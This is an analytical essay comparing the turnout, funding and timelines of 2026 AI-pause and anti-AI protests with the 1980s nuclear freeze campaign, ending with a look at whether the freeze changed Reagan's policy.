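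The crowd sizes that reporters gave were small. KQED counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported dozens at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026) reported that a few dozen students also marched that day at San Diego State University, but does not connect them to Irreplaceable.

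No credible national total seems to exist. If the 50 places averaged between 25 and 50 people, about 1,250 to 2,500 took part. A few larger crowds in big cities could have doubled that. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) listed seven universities whose students were expected at the State House. The total could also be lower, since a site with five people would still count toward the 50.

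Veterans Day 1981 is a fairer comparison for the 2026 student protests than the June 12 rally, which was on a weekend, in one city, with famous musicians. The 1981 college events on the arms race drew an average of nearly 700 people each by the organizers' count, against a few dozen per site in 2026. Even if the organizers exaggerated fivefold, the average was still well over 100. But the 1981 events were largely talks, and attending one takes less commitment than leaving class to protest. The organizers also had far longer to prepare, since the Call had been out for 19 months, while Irreplaceable was less than eight weeks old.

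Protesters had a wide range of complaints. In San Francisco they carried signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers." WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reported that students there were mostly worried about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants before a person sees them. In Boston the head of the Massachusetts Teachers Association asked for "educators, not ed-tech," according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

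Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* describes a student organizer at the Colorado School of Mines who talked about cheating, the climate and classmates who had studied programming for four years and then found that employers no longer wanted them. The organizer in downtown Denver demanded a freeze on AI, which he explained as a statewide moratorium and guardrails for data centers. The Howard University protest was also announced as an effort to freeze data center construction.

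Extinction hardly appears in these accounts outside the organizers' summaries, although Irreplaceable's website opened with a list of insiders saying that AI could kill everyone. Local television reports are short and reporters choose what to quote, so some marchers may have talked about extinction off camera. Still, "freeze AI" evidently meant different things to different marchers. A state can stop a data center without affecting what OpenAI trains in another state, and cancelling a university contract does not change the technology.

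The autumn protests reached a wider range of people, though the individual crowds had not grown. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* had described the crowd at the March protest in San Francisco as mostly men and nearly all white. By October, a historically Black university, a teachers' union and a nurses' union were involved.

### November's protests

Parents and teachers held the next protests, over a dispute with Google. On Election Day the company announced that it would turn off its AI tools for school systems unless administrators opted in. Google counted its search engine among those tools, so districts that restricted AI could also lose search. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) reports that an alliance of parent groups responded on 11 November with rallies in New York and six other cities. About 30 people protested in Chicago, according to Seminera,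 in *Protests in Chicago After Google Warns Schools About Disabling AI Feature*.

These groups had already won a one-year ban on generative AI for New York City students through eighth grade, and one coalition there wanted a two-year pause covering every public school. These measures restrict the use of AI rather than its development, but they resemble the freeze's town meetings because parents can influence a school board in a way they can't influence the training of a new model, and one city's ban gives other cities an example.

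In New Haven, Connecticut, nearly 200 students walked out of the Educational Center for the Arts after the school used AI to make a poster celebrating a student named Gabriel. It was the largest crowd that reporters counted at any one American site that autumn. According to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026), Gabriel contacted another student, Ash Emka, and the two planned a petition and then the walkout. The principal said students who left would be marked absent.

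In early October, hundreds of people rallied outside the London headquarters of Palantir, an American software company. PauseAI's British branch led its march to Downing Street on 21 November. The table lists these numbers with the others from the autumn.

| Date | Place | Turnout | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early October | London, Palantir | Hundreds | Palantir |
| 20 October | San Francisco, OpenAI | About two dozen | AI development, data centers |
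| 20 October | SUNY Purchase | Dozens | AI development |
| 20 October | San Diego State | A few dozen | University's OpenAI contract |
| 11 November | Chicago, Google | About 30 | AI in schools |
| Mid-November | New Haven | Nearly 200 | School's use of AI |
| 21 November | London, Downing Street | Hundreds | AI development |

The London figure is too vague to show whether the movement had grown since February, when Transformer estimated 300 marchers. Miller had claimed that attendance doubled about every seven months, which would have meant about 700 people by late November. "Hundreds" could mean 700 or 250. Neither number would suggest that frightening news over the summer and autumn had multiplied the crowds as it had multiplied the sign-ups.

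Pull the Plug, which had about 300 members in October, called its own march for Saturday 5 December, starting at the BBC's headquarters. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for democratic oversight and regulation rather than a pause. The organizers used the sign-up form to ask people whether they wanted to march with a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student group, so they were trying to bring in existing networks.

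### Alarm and organizing together

Irreplaceable launched about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack and eleven days before Coxon's warning. It can't have been a response to Coxon, but it recruited in the weeks when AI was most in the news. Nobody can therefore separate the effect of its organizing from the effect of public alarm, or tell how many of the students who turned out on 20 October would have done so in a normal year.

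PauseAI's sign-ups suggest that alarm creates volunteers quickly, even for an organization with little money, but the marches suggest that most of those volunteers had not brought many other people with them by November. The organizing explanation predicts roughly this pattern. However, Irreplaceable used paid staff to ask people to come and still got only a few dozen per site.

The campaign had little time to recruit. An organizer hired on the day of the launch would have had 38 working days for a dozen colleges, or about three days for each. Two or three dozen people is not a bad result for three days' work on a campus where the organizer probably knew nobody. By the earlier estimates of cost and turnout, Irreplaceable spent $54 to $108 per participant. At that rate, bringing 750,000 people to Central Park would cost at least $40 million, which is too much, but the cost per participant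 should fall if the first participants bring their friends. Only a second walkout on the same campuses would show whether it does.

The New Haven students managed without a paid organizer because they had a sudden grievance about someone they knew, a target who could meet their demand, and 200 classmates in the same building. A small school also has many personal ties of the kind that brought out the Dutch marchers. The case is weak evidence of demand for a pause, since the students were objecting to a poster and to companies training AI on their art. But it does suggest that many young people will act on a complaint about AI when it affects them or someone they know and the people around them are acting too.

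People inside the movement disagree about what it lacks most. 80,000 Hours thinks it is salience, and expects future AI incidents to raise it suddenly. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, published on 25 November, thinks it is money, and calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety. Gates wants new funds within weeks because the time left to slow AI is probably short and money takes time to produce results. Gates also founded Humans in Control, one of the walkout's partners, and the groups seeking money wrote most of their own descriptions in the post, which nobody checked.

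Irreplaceable could test the disagreement with its own records. Its organizers covered only some colleges, so it could compare turnout at similar colleges with and without a paid organizer. Since the national news was the same for both groups, the difference would show what an organizer adds. The comparison would be unfair if the group sent its organizers to the most promising colleges first, as most campaigns would.

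## What the freeze's speed implies about an AI pause

Lovely, the journalist who wrote *Freeze AI!*, thinks that people who want to stop AI don't need to "reinvent the wheel." A small group with a plain, bilateral demand filled Central Park in just over two years, and Lovely wants campaigners to copy its methods. A skeptic could argue instead that if the freeze grew that fast on almost no money, a popular cause needs little help, so a movement that still draws hundreds after three years can't be very popular.

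### The argument that AI groups lack organizers

The optimistic argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Most Americans favored a two-sided halt before the freeze campaign began.
2. Support hardly changed while the number of people taking part grew enormously.
3. So organizing, not a change of opinion, produced the growth.
4. Most Americans now favor slowing or pausing AI.
5. AI pause groups have done little organizing, because they have had little to do it with.
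6. Therefore a large investment in organizing would produce a large movement.

The evidence supports the claims about opinion in the 1980s fairly well. Gallup found support for a freeze close to 70 percent for fifteen months, and voters in western Massachusetts approved one before there was a national campaign.

Steady polls are much weaker evidence about organizing. Agreement can stay at 70 percent while the people who agree become far more willing to act on it. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) cites a September 1981 Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility, and 30 percent rated the chances as "good" or "certain." Someone who would have agreed with a freeze in 1978 without acting on it might have collected signatures in 1981. Steady support makes it unlikely that persuasion caused the campaign's growth, but alarm could have.

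Polls also suggest that most people favor slowing or pausing AI, though slowing is more popular than a halt. AI came 22nd when David Shor ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters, but that is weaker evidence against demand for a pause than it seems, because the freeze wasn't a top issue either. In 1982 voters cared far more about the economy, and perhaps one freeze supporter in twenty would have chosen a candidate because of the freeze.

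PauseAI has spent about $200,000 a year, more than the freeze's national office had in its first year even after adjusting for inflation, but it had no network of older groups to work through. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* explains part of the reason: people worried about AI have mostly worked behind the scenes, and they still disagree about whether to seek broad public support as the climate movement did. The shortage of organizers therefore partly reflects a choice, and it isn't evidence that donors tried mass organizing and failed.

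Even if organizing did produce the freeze, money may not buy the same kind of organizing. Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI, got more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, to sign a letter in May 2026 asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, some Trump allies suspect the group is a front for wealthy donors because effective altruists helped found it. Critics accused the freeze of much the same thing, but the Quakers who helped launch it could point to six decades of public work, a record that a new organization can't quickly acquire.

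### The argument that few people would act

The pessimistic argument starts from the campaign's accounts:

1. The freeze grew on very little new money.
2. So it grew with very little organizing effort.
3. So strong demand must have produced the growth.
4. Strong demand for any cause will show itself cheaply in the same way.
5. AI pause groups have had as much money as the early freeze and more time, yet they draw hundreds.
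6. Therefore fewer people would act for an AI pause than would have acted for the freeze.

The freeze's organizers spent little cash at first, as the $15,000 drive in western Massachusetts shows. But Howard Lisnoff, who canvassed for the freeze in Rhode Island, remembers it in CounterPunch as "a very expensive endeavor," with bake sales, yard sales, concerts, planning meetings and petition blitzes. He meant effort as much as money. A campaign can do a great deal of organizing with almost no money if other people supply the work.

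A defender of the pessimistic argument could reasonably reply that volunteers ran the bake sales, and that volunteering is itself a form of demand. Counting their evenings as investment would then treat the demand we are trying to explain as one of its own causes. This reply works for newcomers, such as the 300 people who gave out leaflets in western Massachusetts, but not for the salaried Quaker staff, the offices and the mailing lists, which existed whether or not anyone cared about a freeze.

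Earlier history also casts doubt on the idea that strong demand becomes visible with little effort. In 1951 most Americans expected a world war, and hardly anyone protested. They may have seen no use in marching, which would mean demand was low all along, or they may have feared being called communists. Either way, intense public feeling was not enough to produce a movement.

Some evidence also supports the idea. PauseAI gained 681 volunteers in one week of September 2026 without a large recruiting drive, so some demand evidently existed already. It was small compared with the support the freeze had by 1982, though signatures are a poor measure of demand for either cause. Lisnoff recalls a worker at Electric Boat, which built nuclear submarines, happily signing the freeze petition. Lisnoff thought he signed because it meant nothing and took no effort.

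### Whether inherited organizations count as earlier investment

Both arguments depend on whether the Quaker offices, church networks and peace groups that already existed in 1980 count as investment in the freeze. If they do, the movement required a large investment, much of it made before the campaign began, rather than a small one.

Forsberg thought there were a few hundred local peace chapters before the freeze. The median small peace group in Colwell and Bond's 1988 survey spent about $17,500 a year in 2026 dollars, so a new campaign would need roughly $5.3 million a year to support 300 such groups. But those groups had a median of 63 members, while the chapters of 1979 probably had 10 to 20. If costs are proportional to membership, a network of 300 chapters that size would cost about $1.3 million a year. Even that is more than twice what PauseAI has spent in its whole existence, and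 it leaves out the 40 or 50 national groups.

The chapters were useful because their members knew and trusted one another, had run meetings together, and could each bring a neighbor. The budget also leaves this out. A donor who paid for 300 new chapters in January would not have members like that by June.

There are good reasons not to give these organizations all the credit. In 1979 the religious groups were using the same offices and mailing lists to campaign for their unilateral moratorium, yet the peace movement was near its lowest point, so the network alone was not enough. By 1982 the demand covered both sides, Reagan was president, and the public had heard a great deal about nuclear war. Any of these changes could have made the difference.

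The other reason is that almost every movement can claim some earlier group as an ancestor. If all of these groups count, every movement will look expensive, and no evidence could disprove the claim that organizing matters. A fair rule is to count only what the campaign used and would otherwise have had to buy, such as the staff time that the religious groups gave to the Call. The general wealth of American churches wouldn't count.

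The organizations that joined the freeze later are better evidence of demand than of investment. Wittner lists endorsements from associations of nurses, pediatricians, school administrators and university women, along with the U.S. Conference of Mayors, and says that many of the hundreds of national bodies that joined had never taken a position on defense. These groups were not built for peace work, so their leaders had to decide that members would accept an endorsement, and probably that some were asking for one. The AFL-CIO took until October 1983 to decide.

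Most of these bodies still exist, and an AI campaign can ask for their support too. National Nurses United joined the October walkout. If the churches and professional associations turn AI campaigners down, that will suggest weak demand among their members. It isn't clear that campaigners have approached many of them yet, since Irreplaceable was less than two months old when it held the walkout.

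So the older peace groups count as earlier investment, and the freeze cost far more than its first budget suggests. That removes the main support for the pessimistic argument. It helps the optimistic argument less than one might expect, because the same investment had produced very little until 1980.

### When to start the clock

The 26 months from April 1980 to June 1982 sound fast partly because April 1980 is a late starting point. The rise took seven years if counted from 1975, when Forsberg began speaking to peace groups. It took five years counting from the founding of Mobilization for Survival in 1977, and 25 counting from the founding of SANE in 1957.

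The starting date matters just as much for AI. The table shows when an AI pause movement would reach each of the freeze's milestones at the same pace, counting from either PauseAI's founding or the public alarm of September 2026.

| Freeze milestone | Months after the Call | Counting from May 2023 | Counting from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Massachusetts vote | 7 | December 2023 | April 2027 |
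| First national conference | 11 | April 2024 | August 2027 |
| Vermont town meetings | 23 | April 2025 | August 2028 |
| June 12 rally | 26 | July 2025 | November 2028 |

Counting from 2023, AI pause protest has clearly fallen short of the freeze's pace. To match it, PauseAI would have had to hold a rally of 750,000 by July 2025, but its London protest that June drew a few dozen people. The movement isn't late if the count starts in September 2026. Two months after the Call, in June 1980, the freeze consisted of a pamphlet in peace newsletters and a signature drive in one part of Massachusetts. By its own second month, the AI movement had held protests in about 50 places.

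There is some case for the later date. Forsberg gave her proposal to organizations that could spread it immediately, and nothing similar happened for AI until Irreplaceable recruited partners such as Sunrise Movement and Public Citizen. Insiders had argued about the danger in public for years, but in September 2026 a researcher resigned with a warning and several company heads called for a slower pace. Going by David Meyer's account of nuclear protest, this is the kind of shift to look for.

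But a start date is of little use if campaigners can move it. If the crowds are still small in November 2028, somebody will say that the movement really began that year. Anyone who prefers September 2026 as the start should also accept the rest of the table, and expect AI campaigners to have won something comparable to the freeze's wins in 59 of 62 towns by about April 2027.

### Doubling every seven months

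Joseph Miller's claim about PauseAI UK gives a different kind of forecast, although he has said himself that nobody should take the exact figure seriously. If attendance doubles every seven months from 300 in February 2026, the time it takes to reach a million is

7 × log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 300) = 7 × 11.7 ≈ 82 months,

which is December 2032. A crowd of 750,000 would arrive about three months earlier. If only half of the February marchers had come for PauseAI, so that the count starts at 150, a million takes seven months longer.

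At the same rate, the crowd in November 2028 would be about 7,900. Reaching 750,000 by then would require attendance to double roughly every three months. That is conceivable, since the number of Vermont towns backing the freeze doubled about every three and a half months between March 1981 and March 1982, but no AI protest group has sustained anything like it. Even doubling every seven months can't continue indefinitely, because attendance would equal Britain's entire population by the summer of 2036.

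The trend can already be checked. Nine months after February 2026 is 1.3 doublings, which implies about 730 marchers in November. The turnout reported from London on the 21st was a vague "hundreds".

A more exact count is available for a different group, Stop the AI Race, which gathered about 150 people outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 14 November, according to a news agency report carried in Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek news page. Its July march had drawn between the low hundreds and 400. Miller made no claim about San Francisco, and turnout in one city is weak evidence about turnout in another. Still, attendance there fell between July and November, while the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's warning brought PauseAI its surge in sign-ups. Stop the AI Race had announced rallies in about 20 cities, so some people may have gone to one nearer home.

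### Why demand and organizing multiply

Turnout is roughly the number of willing people multiplied by the share of them whom organizers reach. Both arguments are therefore probably wrong to assume that a single cause explains the difference in turnout between Central Park and London.

Suppose 30,000 people in a country would march for a pause if asked, and a campaign reaches one in a hundred. For simplicity, suppose everyone it reaches comes.

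| | Organizers reach 1 in 100 | Organizers reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 willing people | 300 marchers | 3,000 marchers |
| 300,000 willing people | 3,000 marchers | 30,000 marchers |

If a march would otherwise draw 300 people, a frightening year that makes ten times as many people willing to march adds 2,700. A campaign that gets ten times better at reaching people also adds 2,700. If both happen, the crowd grows to 30,000, which is 24,300 more than the two effects would produce if they simply added up. Those 24,300 people march only because the fear and the better organizing came together, so their turnout can't be credited to one or the other.

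The New York rally was about 2,500 times the size of the London march. If the freeze had 50 times as many people willing to attend and reached 50 times as large a share of them, those two factors would account for the difference. AI pause groups could therefore lack both demand and organization, but each to a lesser degree than the crowd sizes suggest.

In the example, improving a campaign's reach from one in a hundred to one in ten brings 2,700 more marchers in a quiet year and 27,000 more in a frightening one. But organizers need months to learn the job and find local volunteers, so a donor who waits for the frightening year will probably pay for them too late. Waging Nonviolence (2025), a publication about protest movements, argues that a shocking event mostly amplifies movements that already exist, citing Chernobyl, which mobilized the anti-nuclear movement, and the murder of George Floyd,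 which revived Black Lives Matter.

The autumn of 2026 only partly fits this picture. PauseAI's sign-ups rose about fourfold, but its marches don't seem to have grown. Perhaps a handful of staff reached a smaller share of a larger pool, which would cancel the gain, or many of the people who signed up never intended to march. The table also overstates what organizers can achieve, because real campaigns invite the keenest people first.

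### How the two cases differ

By 1980 people had known for 35 years what a nuclear weapon could do to a city. No AI system has done anything comparable, so campaigners who warn of extinction have to convince people that the danger exists before asking them to act. *Today’s AI Threat*, from Stanford's CISAC, calls the comparison between AI and the immediate effects of nuclear attack misleadingly simple, and compares AI to nuclear winter instead. Scientists disagreed about nuclear winter, and the theory became public only after the largest freeze protests, so the campaign doesn't show how well that kind of danger motivates people to protest.

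Nuclear weapons had no everyday use, but Lovely points out that the public adopted ChatGPT faster than any earlier consumer software, so an AI campaign asks many people to oppose further development of something they like. This may matter less than it sounds, since they could keep using existing AI during a pause.

Reagan also gave the freeze someone to oppose. In Lovely's account, he unintentionally helped the movement because his military policy united mainstream Democrats, pacifists, retired admirals, film stars, labor unions, and people who wanted a balanced budget. AI campaigners have no such figure. According to the Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a conservative critique from August 2026, Trump moved that summer from a hands-off policy to limiting the release of AI models. Some of his best-known supporters want stricter rules than he does. AI company heads are natural targets,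 but several say they also want a slower pace.

The freeze campaign gave its supporters an easy first job, which AI groups have mostly failed to do. Cortright credits Randy Kehler with the local referendum model. The Massachusetts question asked voters to instruct state officials to back a resolution urging the White House to propose a freeze, so a yes vote could affect missiles only indirectly. It still gave volunteers a reason to knock on doors and a deadline. AI groups usually ask people to march, sign something or write to a politician. Vermont towns still meet every March, and a pause group could put an advisory question to them. The vote would be a better measure of demand than another march in London, because it would count people who don't already belong to the movement.

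Forsberg's plan called for several years of local work before any legislation. When Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution anyway, Cortright writes, the campaign had little choice but to go along, and amendments made the text muddled and contradictory. AI campaigners, by contrast, had bills before they had a movement. Besides his bill with Greg Casar, Bernie Sanders has one with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban related exports and the building of more AI computing power in the United States. Both bills tie the pause to the left, whereas the freeze had a Republican cosponsor from its first day in the Senate. The Free Beacon's description of Sanders as a "many-manored socialist" suggests how conservatives will receive a proposal from him.

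The Reagan administration ran the campaign against the freeze, while industry is funding the campaign against AI regulation. Wittner describes a group chaired by Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, with members from the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State and Defense Departments. McFarlane told them to fan out across the country and make speeches. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes Leading the Future, a political committee with $100 million, roughly 170 times what PauseAI has spent since 2023. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored a bill on AI safety standards. The attack boosted his campaign, which had been far from the front of a crowded race. Industry spending could end up giving AI campaigners an opponent to rally against, as Reagan did for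 the freeze.

An AI pause is also harder to define than a nuclear freeze. Satellites can detect a new missile on a test range. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* says that AI fits poorly with treaties on things that states can define, limit and monitor, because its most important effects may come through the other systems it changes. Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), by a former nuclear strategy planner, adds that AI has no equivalent of plutonium and that anyone can copy a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He would limit military uses and computing power instead, and warns against asking the United States to freeze "while China scales."

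A two-sided pause answers that last objection, and several groups now propose one. Semafor reported in July that the research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wants the United States and China to pause frontier AI research together temporarily. The marchers in San Francisco on 14 November wanted a treaty between the two countries, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement in May, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Free Beacon calls that treaty a poor model because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since it was ratified, although four in more than half a century could also be considered a fair result.

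The difficulty of defining a pause probably matters more in Congress than it does for turnout at protests. Experts disputed whether anyone could verify parts of the nuclear freeze, and 750,000 people marched for it anyway. A two-sided demand doesn't seem to be enough on its own to draw a large crowd, since a protest at OpenAI that made one drew 150 people.

### Choosing a famous success

People compare AI protest with the nuclear freeze because the freeze became enormous. Nobody has written a magazine article urging AI campaigners to study the 1979 campaign for a one-sided moratorium, although the same Quakers and clergy ran it from the same offices, and nobody cites the couple of dozen people who marched to the Oak Ridge weapons plant in 2023.

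A fairer comparison would take campaigns that began with a plain demand, majority support in the polls and a small group of committed people, and count how many became mass movements within 26 months. No such count appears to exist, but it would surely show a small minority, since the June 12 rally was the largest political demonstration in the country's history up to then.

This weakens both arguments. If the freeze was a rare exception, an AI group that copies its methods should not expect its results. But almost no popular cause would have matched the freeze's speed, and a slower one may still have plenty of willing supporters. PauseAI's small crowds in July 2025 are therefore weaker evidence of low demand than a comparison of the two timelines suggests.

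The end date, June 1982, is also a choice. The movement peaked that month, and only a few thousand people came to lobby in Washington nine months later.

### Whether the freeze changed Reagan's policy

A movement can grow quickly and still achieve nothing. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (National Review, 1 December), dismisses the comparison for roughly that reason. He calls the people who want to freeze AI its most dogmatic opponents, and he recalls the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the nuclear freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." This criticism of the proposal is relevant to whether anyone should want to repeat the experience, but not to how many people would march for an AI pause, because bad ideas can draw large crowds too.

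Lovely's confidence depends on the same issue. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, a post asking readers to support his book on AI, he says that studying how the freeze changed Reagan's position on arms control helped convince him that stopping AI is "eminently achievable." If the freeze did not change Reagan's position, the size of its rally is much less encouraging.

There is good evidence that the freeze campaign changed what Reagan said. On 17 April 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution and the day before Ground Zero Week, he said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." He kept repeating the line, most famously in his 1984 State of the Union address. David Gergen, who ran White House communications, later said that many in the administration saw the freeze as a dagger pointed at its defense program. Wittner quotes Reagan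 telling his secretary of state in the fall of 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Cortright, writing for the Kroc Institute, stresses that Reagan softened his tone before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, so Gorbachev can't explain the change.

The evidence that the freeze changed the weapons themselves is more mixed. Reagan won re-election, and the US and Soviet governments never negotiated a freeze. He had offered to trade away medium-range missiles before the resolution reached Congress, so he wasn't simply reacting to it. The major treaties came after the mass protests had ended, with a Soviet leader who wanted them. Wittner counters that Gorbachev credited the peace movements and took advice from their leaders, including some from the freeze campaign. This kind of claim is hard to establish.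 A reviewer for Air University Press, for example, accepts much of *Dreams for a Decade*, a history of nuclear abolitionism, but finds it difficult to prove that abolitionist ideas were a major reason Gorbachev let nations leave the Soviet Union.

The movement's influence is easiest to trace in Congress. Cortright credits a separate campaign against the MX, which ran alongside the freeze, with helping to cut the planned number of missiles from 200 to 50. After 1984, freeze activists asked Congress to halt weapons work by refusing to fund it, and in 1992 Congress cut off money for nuclear tests.

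Most of these judgments come from people with a stake in the answer. Cortright led SANE during the campaign, and Wittner writes as a sympathizer. These writers also disagree with one another. Cortright thinks Maar goes too far in saying that Reagan's re-election did the campaign "irreparable damage," since SANE's membership kept growing afterwards. Lisnoff, who gave up his weekends for the freeze, thinks it amounted to "less than nothing" and that Reagan ignored it completely. He is wrong about Reagan, who made speeches against the freeze and had officials from half a dozen agencies campaigning to defeat it.

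The freeze seems to have changed Reagan's language, helped Congress restrain some weapons, and played a smaller and uncertain part in the treaties. Its clearest legislative result, the end of funding for nuclear testing, came ten years after the Central Park rally. Many AI protesters believe they have much less time. If an AI movement matched the freeze's pace from September 2026 onward, it would hold its equivalent of the Central Park rally in November 2028 and win its equivalent of the test cutoff in about 2038.
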